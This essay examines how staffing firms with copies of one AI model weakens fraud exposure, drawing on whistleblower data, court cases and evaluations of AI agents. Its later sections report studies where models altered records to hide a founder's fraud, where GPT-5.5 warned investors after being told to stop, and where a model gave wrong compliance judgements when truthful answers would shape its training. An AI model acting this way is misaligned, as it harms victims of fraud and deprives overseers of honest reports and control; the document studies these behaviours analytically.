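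Retaliation is another weak point. Kleven and colleagues assume that firms can't punish informants severely unless they turn to organised crime. They accept that the threat of dismissal would make enforcement harder, but think it would not fundamentally change their results. They may be underestimating the problem, since whistleblowing harmed careers in 43–57% of the cases Beri studied, and fear of retaliation was a common obstacle. Even in a large firm, e can be low for everybody if the staff have all seen an informant punished.

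The assumption that an informant can prove what he says looks sounder, except when a business pays wages in cash. A business that formally pays people has to record what it paid, and an employee who knows the records can tell an auditor where to look, or may even bring them along. In 2007 an employee of HSBC Switzerland took the bank's internal records on more than 30,000 clients and gave them to the French government, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Tax evasion and inequality*.

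Collusion still happens in practice. Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle, in *Collusive tax evasion by employers and employees*, studied 2,462 Norwegian firms, some of which the tax authority had randomly chosen for on-site audits. Firms in the audit group later reported 18% more in wages than the others, so many employers and workers had presumably been under-reporting together. The effect was stronger at firms with few employees, as the model predicts. The study also shows that inspectors can uncover or deter some collusion without an informant, which makes small firms easier to police than the formula suggests.

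### Replacing people with copies of one AI model

Suppose a firm replaces the 110 employees with 110 copies of one AI model, each with access to the true books. This again extends the economic model beyond its original scope. If there is a 1% chance that the AI model is of a kind that discloses tax fraud, and all the copies act alike, then either all 110 disclose or none do. The chance of exposure is therefore 1%, compared with 67% for people, and the expected cost of evading $1 million falls from about $1 million to $15,000. Adding another thousand copies would not change the firm's risk.

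If the developer has instead trained every copy to disclose tax fraud, exposure is nearly certain, as it would be with a single copy. The number of agents doesn't affect the likelihood of exposure in either case. A large human workforce deters evasion because many employees decide separately whether to talk, whereas 110 identical agents may in effect make only one decision.

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. Suppose the copies act as one on some occasions and independently on the rest. If each happens half the time, the chance of exposure with 110 copies is about 34%, half of what it would be with 110 people. If the copies act as one on more than about a third of occasions, the chance of exposure can't reach the two thirds needed to deter evasion at a fine of half the tax, however many copies there are.

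A defender of AI agents could reply that identical copies may respond differently to the same ledger, because an AI model usually chooses its output partly at random. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of disclosing, 110 copies are as likely to produce a disclosure as 110 people with the same chance. Agents could even be more likely to disclose, because they have no careers for the firm to threaten and might read the books every night. An agent with an independent 1% chance of disclosing each night would have about a 97% chance of doing so within a year.

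A dishonest owner can test whether an AI agent would report him. He can run a trial copy through a thousand sets of fake books and see whether it ever contacts the tax authority. If it does, he can change its instructions, remove its access to email or buy a different AI model. He couldn't test a human bookkeeper this way before hiring her. The test is imperfect, since an agent may behave differently with real books, but dishonest firms would still tend to end up with agents that don't report fraud, even if the average agent would.

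Human insiders expect a share of the evaded tax, and the state can offer them a larger reward for reporting the firm. An AI agent, as firms now use it, owns nothing, so the state has no reward to offer it and the owner can keep the whole saving.

Research on how alike AI agents are has mostly measured whether they make the same mistakes, not whether they would make the same decision about reporting fraud. Still, the results give little support for treating agents as separate witnesses. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same AI model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

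Buying AI models from several developers seems to make their errors somewhat more independent, but less than one might expect, and how much depends on the task and the measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation and the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3. In the prediction-market experiments, the correlation was about 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model.

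Better AI models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. Few firms have a reason to mix suppliers. They normally run every agent on the same underlying AI model, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), because variety costs money and standard parts are easier to maintain. Agents that work together also tend to adopt what looks like the majority view, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so agents that start out different may not stay different.

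Copies with different jobs might differ more in whether they disclose misconduct than in what they forecast. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) cites earlier research on how prompts, task complexity and available tools affect whether agents disclose misconduct. But the firm writes the prompts and supplies the tools. An owner who wanted 110 independent agents could probably make them more independent than they would be by default, but an owner with something to hide will not try.

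### Outsiders who know something

People outside a firm could expose it too. Kleven and colleagues note that customers, suppliers, shareholders and lenders also hold information, and that N could include them. By that count, a company with two employees and half a million customers has a large N. These outsiders are also independent in the sense that matters, because the firm did not choose their values or write their instructions.

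Most customers know only about their own dealings with a firm, so the version of the model with private knowledge fits them better. A firm can deal honestly with the customers who might complain and cheat in its dealings with the rest. Customers also have little reason to care whether a shop declares its sales.

The Brazilian state of São Paulo offered tax rebates and lottery tickets to shoppers who asked for receipts, and let them check online whether the shop had reported the sale and complain if it had not. Naritomi, in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, compared retailers with wholesalers, who sell mostly to other firms, and found that the scheme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. The effect was larger in sectors where firms sell to many different consumers, as one would expect if the number of potential informants matters. After a first complaint, firms reported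 7% more receipts.

The same approach could work on a shop that AI agents run, because it needs nothing from the staff. However, it verifies sales much better than profits. Retailers in São Paulo reported higher expenses once they had to declare more revenue. Those expenses offset only part of the extra tax, but shoppers could not have known whether they were real.

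## Disclosure of wrongdoing by insiders

A company's bookkeeper probably knows whether its expenses are real. Suppose an American company with 200 employees pays $3 million to a consultancy. The bank's records match the company's accounts, so an inspector has no reason to look further. But the bookkeeper knows that the consultancy belongs to the owner's cousin and never did any work, and that the finance director asked her to backdate the contract.

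If an insider talks to an inspector, the inspector learns that something is wrong, which of several thousand contracts to ask for, and that the finance director knew. The director's knowledge matters because fraud requires an intent to deceive, and payment records look much the same whether a company is dishonest or careless.

Whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing, usually come across it while doing their jobs, without having to search for it. In Beri's 30 cases, at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and between 20% and 33% had taken part in it.

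### How often employees expose fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each large American corporate fraud between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that courts had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and a few other kinds, which left 216 cases. Nearly all such suits settle without an admission of wrongdoing, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

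For each case in "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles to find whoever had started the chain of events, who was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. They credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the insider who became famous for it. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they chose as the start of each exposure, so they had probably found the right moment in most cases.

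In roughly a third of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, exposed 7%. In their 2007 working paper, Dyck and colleagues had put employees at 19%, auditors at 14% and the SEC at 6%. The order is the same in both versions, and the two-point difference for employees is only about three cases. The true share for employees may be higher than either figure, since they may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others who got the credit.

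Employees expose far more fraud when they can legally collect a reward for it. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In one sample of frauds, employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% of those in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

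Most employees who disclosed wrongdoing could expect no reward. Of those who gave their names in Dyck and colleagues' study, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties, and many said that they wouldn't do it again. The study found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had made any difference. The SEC now pays rewards, but it awarded only $60 million in fiscal 2025, a steep fall from previous years, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Human disclosure can therefore weaken for reasons unrelated to AI.

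A second large dataset comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that asks its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to 43% of detections, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so employee tips led to the detection of roughly a quarter of the cases.

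Beri's figure is much higher, with employees of the offending organization bringing at least 90% of the cases. But the sample came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it represents famous whistleblowers rather than the people who usually detect fraud. The organizations were also huge, with a median of about 38,000 employees. Beri cites an SEC finding that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders, which is probably closer to the usual share.

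### Would the same frauds stay hidden?

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17% of large frauds, but they recorded only who exposed each fraud first. If the employee had kept quiet, a journalist or regulator might have found the same fraud a year later, though such a delay can be expensive. If every company replaced its staff with AI agents, the share of large frauds that would go unexposed as a result could therefore be lower than 17%.

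The ACFE figures deserve even less weight, because they mostly describe a different problem, in which the employer is the victim. ACFE defines occupational fraud as people enriching themselves by misusing their employer's resources. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Ordinary employees were responsible for 41% of cases, and managers for another 41%. A company without staff has nobody to pad expense claims or steal stock, so removing employees would eliminate many of these frauds as well as the people who used to report them.

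Frauds by owners and executives would remain even with few employees. They made up only 16% of ACFE's cases, but their median loss was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. Outsiders also have the most reason to worry about these frauds, because an owner who cheats investors or the tax authority won't investigate himself.

Customers and suppliers would also remain as sources of tips. Customers gave 21% of the tips in ACFE's data and vendors gave 11%. Many of these tips come through reporting hotlines. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that 73% of the companies in the data had a hotline, but only 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees did. A company with two employees could easily set up a hotline for its customers, but the owner would probably answer it, so a customer who suspected the owner would have to go to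 a regulator instead.

There are also reasons to think the loss would be larger than the figures imply. Both datasets contain only discovered frauds, so nobody knows how many others employees kept secret or didn't know about. The data also omit frauds that never happened because the boss expected somebody to talk, which is the deterrent effect the exposure formula describes. If staff prevent more fraud than they expose, studies of detected fraud could miss most of the damage from removing them.

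Dyck and colleagues studied large, publicly traded companies. A private company with few employees would also lack several of the other groups that exposed frauds in their sample.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of 152 cases | At a private company with two employees |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Only two people could |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | No traded shares to bet against |
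| Financial analysts | 13–14% | Few or none follow the company |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Much as before |
| Media | 13% | Fewer people to interview |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Often no audit |
| SEC | 7% | Few filings to check |

A listed company that replaced its staff would probably lose less fraud detection than the 17% suggests, because short sellers, analysts and journalists would still be watching it. These outsiders seem especially capable when a fraud is large. Dyck and colleagues found that people with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but the researchers could no longer detect this advantage when they gave larger frauds more weight. A private company like Medvi has no short sellers or analysts to make up for its missing staff, however large its revenue.

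Lawmakers may be able to make up for some of the lost employee disclosures by requiring outsiders to look for wrongdoing. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and a 2002 standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. Exposing fraud went against the auditors' commercial interest. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who had audited a fraudulent company without exposing it. But auditors still need evidence to check, and some of it comes from employees' answers.

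### Tests of AI agents as informants

An AI agent that keeps the books sees at least as much as a bookkeeper, so it could in principle report the payment to the cousin's consultancy. Researchers have tested whether agents would report such wrongdoing, using simulations in which the company, the evidence and the authorities are all invented.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes tests in which the AI developer gave models routine office tasks, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. Some models tried to contact outsiders. They were much more likely to do so when working autonomously towards a goal that the wrongdoing threatened, such as patients' wellbeing. When they expected to report back to a human user, they usually told only that user. They also tended to raise the matter inside the company in the test, unless its leaders were clearly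 involved.

The models sometimes tried to report harmless conduct. In one scenario, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The documents stated that this was safe, but messages about keeping it "under wraps" made it sound sinister. Some models still reported it, though less often than real wrongdoing. Anthropic suspects that they were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a whistleblower.

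Later tests found that some models were often willing to hide fraud. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the role of an assistant on the laptop of a founder who was closing his start-up. His files showed that he had paid himself $35,000 as a "consulting fee", and he asked the assistant to tidy up the records before investors saw them. In 119 of 260 runs, the models created or altered records in ways that could hide the evidence. DeepSeek V4 did this in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

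In some other runs, GPT-5.5 acted against the founder. In one, it sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop, but while he was away it warned investors not to rely on the notice he had sent them. The same model in the same scenario could therefore either help with the wrongdoing or report it. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and developed this one against particular models, so the rates are not estimates for real companies or a ranking of models.

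The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on another of these simulations, in which Claude took its concerns about an apparent cover-up to a simulated version of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. When he rejected them, Claude helped an employee challenge the cover-up and coached her on how to blow the whistle, which it could not have done in a company run by agents with no human employees.

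An agent's instructions can matter more than its own inclinations. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* tested whether four models would tell their user about a harmful message to another AI that they came across in a document. The models identified the message to the user in 16 of 128 sessions when nobody had asked for such reports, and in 127 of 128 when the user had added a sentence asking for them. Since one sentence had this effect, another may be enough to stop an agent from reporting, although these reports went to the user and not to the authorities.

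### Should agents report their owners?

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that AI agents should sometimes be able to report the organizations that make or deploy them. Agents now learn secrets much as employees do, and no set of rules can cover every situation, so an agent that never breaks a confidence will sometimes protect serious wrongdoing. Without reports from agents, the public has few ways to find out what an organization's systems are doing.

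Slavkovik and colleagues oppose "random snitching", their term for agents emailing whichever authority they like. Their proposal would protect a report only if the agent had proper access to the information, made a serious allegation against the organization that fit the evidence, and used an approved channel. The agent would normally report first to the organization's own compliance office, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator, but could skip the first step in urgent cases. The system would hide the agent's identity behind a pseudonym and treat any other disclosure of confidential information as a breach.

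Reporting internally first works badly in a company with two employees, because the compliance office is likely to be the owner or another AI agent that he controls. Human whistleblowers also often start inside the organization. Half of those in Beri's cases did, and at least 83% eventually went outside. But a human employee whose boss ignores or fires her can still call a regulator, whereas an owner who gets an unwelcome report from an AI agent can delete the agent.

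If agents skipped this step and went straight to a regulator, even a very low rate of false alarms would add up. If each of America's 30 million businesses without staff ran an agent, and one agent in a thousand wrongly reported its owner each year, regulators would receive about 30,000 false reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips of all kinds in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Human tips are evidently not very accurate either, and regulators could use AI to sort reports, but somebody would still have to investigate the plausible ones.

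A competitor could also send a company forged invoices, hoping that the company's agent would find them and call the authorities. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, agents carried out a planted harmful instruction in only 6 of 512 sessions, so they are fairly good at ignoring instructions from outsiders. But a forged invoice contains no instruction, so the agent has to judge whether the invoice is genuine, often without being able to phone the supplier or ask a colleague.

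A regulator would also need to know that an agent was not distorting its report to get the result it wanted. Lynch and colleagues gave AI models transcripts in which another AI had refused instructions for ethical reasons, and asked them to judge whether it had followed those instructions. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time when it learned that a truthful answer would help to train future models not to refuse, and 17% of the time when the training would discourage compliance. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 86% to about 7%, but mostly because the model then declined to give a usable answer. Human whistleblowers have motives too, and Beri found signs of a grudge in at least a third of cases. But an investigator can ask about a grudge, and whistleblowers at thousands of companies are unlikely to share the same one, whereas copies of an AI model might share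 the same motive.

Honest owners may not want an agent that could report them either. An owner who fears a mistaken report could keep the agent away from sensitive files, and if this became common, agents would know less about dishonest firms too. Anthropic considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current AI systems, because of privacy and because they often misunderstand the limited information they have. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing. Lynch and colleagues read both companies' policies to mean that a model that discovers its user's fraud should refuse to help any further. Refusing makes the fraud harder to commit but does not alert the authorities.

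Even if developers changed these policies, they and the owner would still control the informant. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's producer can monitor and modify its internal workings and behaviour, and has good reasons not to build an agent that reports on its producer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as directly shaping how Claude behaves. A developer can therefore change what a very large number of agents will report by rewriting a few paragraphs. The owner can then test models with fake books and reject any that would still report him.

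Employers also choose their staff and give them orders, but the law limits those orders. An SEC rule forbids anyone to stop individuals from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The owner of the company with 200 employees would break that rule if he ordered his bookkeeper not to contact the SEC. The rule protects individuals, so he could presumably give an AI agent the same order without breaking it.

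## Compelled testimony from human staff

A bookkeeper who never contacts the SEC may still have to answer its questions. If investigators suspect payments to a consultancy run by the owner's cousin, they can order her to appear, put her under oath and ask who told her to backdate the consultancy's contract. She cannot refuse to answer out of loyalty to the owner or fear for her job.

### How the law makes people answer

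A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Lawyers in an American lawsuit can issue one without first asking the judge, and agencies such as the SEC can issue one while they are still investigating. An agency has to ask a court to enforce its subpoena, so a witness who ignores one faces little penalty at first. If she then defies the court's order, a judge can hold her in contempt and fine her or jail her until she complies.

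Lawyers do much of their questioning before trial, in depositions, which are sworn and recorded interviews. At trial, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine the witness, testing her account with questions she hasn't seen in advance. Knowingly lying under oath about something that matters to the case is perjury, punishable under federal law by up to five years in prison.

Lying to a federal investigator can be a crime even without an oath. The businesswoman Martha Stewart went to prison in 2004 for lying to investigators about a share sale and obstructing their inquiry, although prosecutors never charged her with insider trading. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her conviction and that of her stockbroker, whose convictions included perjury. Some inspectors also question staff at work, and federal workplace-safety inspectors may do so in private.

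English law is harsher in that the Serious Fraud Office can make even a suspect answer its questions, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. An American suspect can claim the privilege against self-incrimination unless prosecutors grant him immunity. But English prosecutors generally can't use compelled answers against the person who gave them, so the two systems are more similar than they first appear.

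### What a witness adds to the documents

When a bookkeeper receives a subpoena, her interests diverge from the company's. If she vouches for a false invoice, she risks prison, and her own lawyer will probably tell her so. She may also remember things that nobody wrote down, such as the finance director's explanation of why a contract needed an earlier date.

Investigators can question employees separately. Two people who have agreed on a false story may not have agreed on where they were sitting or who raised the subject first. Investigators can compare 45 pairs of accounts from a meeting of ten people, but only one pair from a meeting of two.

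Prosecutors can also offer leniency to employees who took part in a crime and are willing to testify about it. These employees often know the most. The company may have a reason to name them, because the US Justice Department expects companies seeking leniency to identify the individuals responsible.

Former employees no longer depend on the firm for a salary, and it can't give them orders. Their testimony does not bind the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Are You the Person Most Knowledgeable About PMK Discovery?*, but a jury can still believe it. A company that replaces 198 of its 200 people with agents will have 198 former employees who can describe how it used to work, though their knowledge goes out of date. A company that starts with two people never has these witnesses.

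### What testimony proved at WorldCom

WorldCom was an American telephone company with about 90,000 employees. From 2000 to 2002 it hid its decline, mainly by recording the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as long-term investments rather than current expenses. Its internal auditors found these entries soon after the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, resigned. The ledgers showed that the accounts were false, but not whether Ebbers had known.

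Ebbers left little in writing. Cohen, in *WorldCom Jury Didn't Buy Bernie*, notes that there was no stack of emails in which he ordered anything illegal, because he preferred to deal with people face to face. Several accounting executives had pleaded guilty, but Computerworld's *Ebbers found guilty WorldCom fraud* reports that only one witness said he had discussed the fraud with Ebbers directly. That witness, chief financial officer Scott Sullivan, had also pleaded guilty and hoped for a shorter sentence.

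Sullivan testified that he told Ebbers in 2000 that the company could meet Wall Street's estimates only by making improper entries. McClam's *Financial officer says Ebbers told him to cook the books* reports that Ebbers looked at the figures and said, "We have to hit our numbers." Sullivan took this as an instruction to go ahead. A recording of that sentence alone would have proved very little, since honest executives say the same thing, but Sullivan could tell the jury what he had said just before it and how he had understood the reply.

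The Second Circuit's *United States v. Ebbers* (2006) describes two accountants who thought the entries were wrong and considered resigning. When Sullivan told Ebbers, Ebbers said that "we shouldn't be making adjustments", and he apologized to the accountants' boss, the controller. The accountants' reluctance led to a conversation that suggested Ebbers knew what was going on. Agents that made the same entries without objecting would not have produced this evidence.

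Sullivan spent seven days on the stand, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bernard Ebbers Guilty of Conspiracy and Fraud*. Ebbers testified that he had known nothing, but his story wavered under cross-examination. The jury deliberated for eight days and convicted him on all nine counts. He received 25 years in prison, and Sullivan received five.

On appeal, Ebbers argued that Sullivan's testimony was the only evidence that he had known about the fraud. The court disagreed, because Ebbers had admitted attending meetings about the line fees, reading revenue reports and throwing away a budget report unread. But these admissions were also testimony, and a former prosecutor told PBS NewsHour that the case could have collapsed if the jury had disbelieved Sullivan. Sullivan's testimony was probably necessary for the conviction, though not enough by itself.

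Leniency can also work when only a few people know the secret. Three former deputies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pleaded guilty and testified against him. Bitcoin Magazine reports that one of them, Caroline Ellison, told jurors, "Sam directed me to commit these crimes." She served 14 months, while he received 25 years, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026). Prosecutors could make the same offer to one member of a two-person company. But the FTX deputies testified only after the exchange had collapsed, so leniency is more useful for proving a known fraud than for revealing a hidden one.

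### When the company itself must answer

Lawyers who sue a company often don't know which employee to question. Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets them question the company instead. The lawyers list their topics, and the company must name one or more people to testify for it and prepare them with everything "known or reasonably available to the organization" on those topics. Tinkham and Kappelman explain in *Navigating the Benefits, Risks, and Limitations of Entity Depositions* that this can stop a company from sending one witness after another to deny any knowledge.

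The representative testifies on the company's behalf. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, one witness testified for the company on 27 January 2026 and about his personal knowledge the next day, according to an order by Magistrate Judge Wang (2026).

A representative who testifies for an organization doesn't need to have seen the events. *Corporate Representative Depositions* (Winton, 2013) describes *United States v. Taylor*, a case about the cost of cleaning up decades of pollution. Union Carbide, a chemical company, said that many of the people who knew about the pollution had died or left. The court still required the company to prepare witnesses from documents, former employees and other available sources.

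Suppose the agents at the two-person company chose a supplier, negotiated the price and paid while neither human was watching. A customer sues and asks why the company chose that supplier. Under the reasoning in *Taylor*, the owner can't just say he wasn't involved. He has to read the agents' records, perhaps question the agents, and then answer for the company.

His answers would add nothing to those records. Cross-examining him would test how carefully he had read the logs, but not whether the logs were true. Union Carbide's witnesses also spoke second-hand, but some of the people they relied on were still alive, and the other side could look for them and question them under oath. The two-person company has no such people, and whether an agent's own answers can count as evidence is a separate problem.

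Courts already dislike representatives who just read from notes. A witness representing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, answered one question by reading from his notes for more than 40 minutes. After a break he read for another 18, and the parties agreed that he would have read 93 more pages, according to the Federalist Society's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Sanctions Imposed on CFPB for Litigation Misconduct*. Covington's *Harsh 11th Circ. Rebuke Should Inspire Changes at CFPB* (2023) reports that the appeals court called this an effort to "game the system". Garrity's *Lessons from the Front Lines* notes that such witnesses may normally use notes. The owner of the two-person company could probably use them too, but a judge would expect him to understand what he was reading.

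Penalties for a badly prepared representative vary widely. Barclay Damon's *Federal Court Sanctions Party Where Corporate Representative Answered "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes a case in which the court imposed sanctions after the representative gave that answer over 100 times. But Winton finds that courts seldom use their harshest powers. In one case the judge treated a useless witness as if he had not appeared, yet did not even make the company pay costs.

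A company has no duty to produce a witness on a subject if it doesn't know the answer and has no reasonable way to find out. A firm whose agents keep few records could therefore avoid producing one by truthfully saying that it has no answer.

The rule can also hurt an honest firm. Opponents can use anything the representative says against the company, but the company can generally use his testimony in its own favour only if he has personal knowledge, which he lacks if the agents did everything. An owner wrongly accused of cheating a customer would then have no human witness to testify that the deal was fair, and would have to persuade the court to trust the company's records.

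### When nobody knew

An American company is generally liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit, and courts usually treat what those employees knew as the company's knowledge. Some liability doesn't depend on knowledge. If the company with the cousin's consultancy deducted the $3 million from its taxable profit, it owes about $630,000 in federal tax regardless of what anyone knew or intended.

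The penalty depends on intent. The IRS can add 20% of the unpaid tax ($126,000) for carelessness or 75% ($472,500) for fraud, and the usual three-year time limit doesn't apply to fraud. The documents may be identical in both cases, so the bookkeeper's memory of what the finance director told her could determine whether the government can collect almost $350,000 more in penalties.

Courts have sometimes combined the knowledge of several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report a customer's repeated large cash withdrawals. An appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew about the withdrawals and the reporting rule. But judges have been much less willing to infer a company's intention by combining what several employees thought, and in fraud cases they usually look for at least one person who meant to deceive.

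If agents falsify the accounts without the owner's knowledge, there may be no person who knew about the fraud. The state can still collect the tax, and victims may be able to sue for negligence, but a fraud case is much harder to bring. English law partly addresses this, because since September 2025 a large organization can be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud even if its directors knew nothing about it. But prosecutors still have to show that an employee or another associated person committed the fraud, and an AI agent probably isn't a person for this purpose. Lawmakers could instead attribute an agent's knowledge to the company, and a Delaware proposal includes such presumptions.

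An owner can't always escape liability by avoiding knowledge of a fraud. The judge in Ebbers's trial told the jury that it could treat him as knowing about the fraud if he was aware of a high probability of it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Prosecutors still need evidence that an owner was aware of that probability, and this often comes from somebody who warned the owner.

In the WorldCom case, Sullivan and Ebbers discussed the false entries at a dinner in Washington, and nobody recorded what they said. An owner has to instruct AI agents through software, which can keep every word. Those records might well be better evidence than Sullivan's memory if somebody other than the owner held them, but an owner who holds them can delete them. He could also just tell his agents to "hit the numbers", and prosecutors would then have that ambiguous sentence but no employee like Sullivan to explain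 what it meant.

### Where testimony fails

Human testimony is often poor evidence. American lawyers may rehearse witnesses before they testify, which English barristers may not do. The company also chooses who testifies on its behalf under Rule 30(b)(6). Tinkham and Kappelman advise picking someone who will seem credible. If that person's view differs significantly from the company's, they recommend finding another witness or changing the company's position.

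Witnesses forget, or say they do. Light Reading reported that Ebbers's lawyer explained his client's lapses at trial by saying that "when you're 63, there are some issues with memory". A complete log avoids this problem. Witnesses who hope for leniency also have a reason to tell prosecutors what they want to hear, so the jury needs to know about any deal.

Tinkham and Kappelman warn that preparing a company's representative to testify can take almost as long as preparing for trial. American civil courts normally limit each side to ten depositions of up to seven hours each, so in a lawsuit the difference between the two companies is closer to ten witnesses against two than to 200 against two. The larger company's opponents can still choose the ten most useful people, and the limit does not apply to government investigators.

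A witness's loyalty matters more when there are few people to ask. In a federal criminal trial, a wife can usually refuse to testify against her husband. A brother has no such right but may be just as reluctant to testify.

The privilege against self-incrimination is probably the most serious obstacle to compelling testimony in a small firm. At a company with 200 employees, many people have seen something suspicious without doing anything wrong, so they have no reason to claim the privilege, while at a company with two, everyone who knows about a crime may have taken part in it. Prosecutors can force one of the two to testify by granting immunity, but this makes it much harder to prosecute that person later.

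A company has no privilege against self-incrimination. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court said that a company facing written questions must appoint somebody who can answer them without incriminating himself. The Court did not decide what should happen if no such person exists. That could easily happen at a company with two employees, though it would be unusual at one with 200.

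## Questioning an AI agent in litigation or an investigation

If both people at a two-person company claim the privilege against self-incrimination, investigators may want to question its AI agents instead. The agents can't claim the privilege, and they may have handled the suspicious transactions while neither human was watching.

At the company with two employees, an agent would have approved the invoices for the $3 million that went to the consultancy run by the owner's cousin. Investigators would want to know why, and whether the owner told it to skip the usual checks. They could question the agent that is running today (a live interview). They could rebuild the agent as it was on the day of the payment and question that (a restored interview). Or they could give the rebuilt agent its original task with one detail changed, and watch what it does (a rerun). These three methods need different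 records and prove different things.

### Live interviews, restored interviews and reruns

| | What must survive | Who controls it | What the result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interview | The agent's current notes and files | The company | What the agent reports today, and where the relevant documents are |
| Restored interview | The model version, and the instructions, files and settings of the time | The developer usually holds the model, and the company holds most of the rest | What explanation the agent would have given at the time |
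| Rerun | The same, plus a working imitation of the bank, suppliers and other systems the agent dealt with | The developer and the company, although investigators can build the imitation | How much a particular fact or instruction changes what the agent does |

An AI model doesn't normally learn from the tasks it performs for a company. An agent can recall a payment only if its software saved some text about the payment and adds that text to the model's context, which is the text the model has available when it produces an answer. In a live interview, the agent searches the notes and files it can reach and writes an answer from them. If the files cover the payment, the answer is a summary of documents that investigators could read for themselves. If they don't, the answer is a guess that may sound just as confident.

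The owner also controls almost everything that goes into a live interview. An hour beforehand, he could add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to describe the consultancy's work as market research, then delete the line afterwards. A human bookkeeper would remember being coached like this, but the agent may not. The developer may also have replaced the model since the payment, in which case investigators would be questioning a different model from the one in use at the time.

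Interviewing a restored copy of the agent avoids these problems if the old model and its context both survive. Developers retire old models, though Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of those it has released publicly. If the company used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, investigators don't need the developer's help to get it. They still need the context, and the company can edit its copy.

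Even a perfectly restored agent may not reveal why it acted, because explaining a decision is a new task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared what AI agents did with what the same models reported when asked separately. In three cases an agent chose to move into a wall, and each time the model correctly reported that the way was blocked. The paper warns that such reports may recover information that the model didn't use in the original decision. A restored agent might recognise that the consultancy was a sham only because an investigator asked about it, and a court could wrongly conclude that the agent had noticed at the time and paid anyway.

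Reruns don't depend on the agent's explanation. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, used a similar method to study agents that exceed their authority. They wrote each task in two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line of company policy or a message from the owner. They kept the tools and the starting point for the model's random choices the same, so any difference in behaviour came from that fact.

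Reruns can provide some evidence about a deleted record. Suppose investigators suspect that the owner told the agent to pay the consultancy without checking, then deleted the message. They run the task 200 times with such a message and 200 times without it. If the agent pays in 190 runs with the message and 12 without, the actual payment was about 16 times as likely to occur if the owner sent the message than if he didn't. Investigators who initially saw a 10% chance that he sent it should raise their estimate to about 64%.

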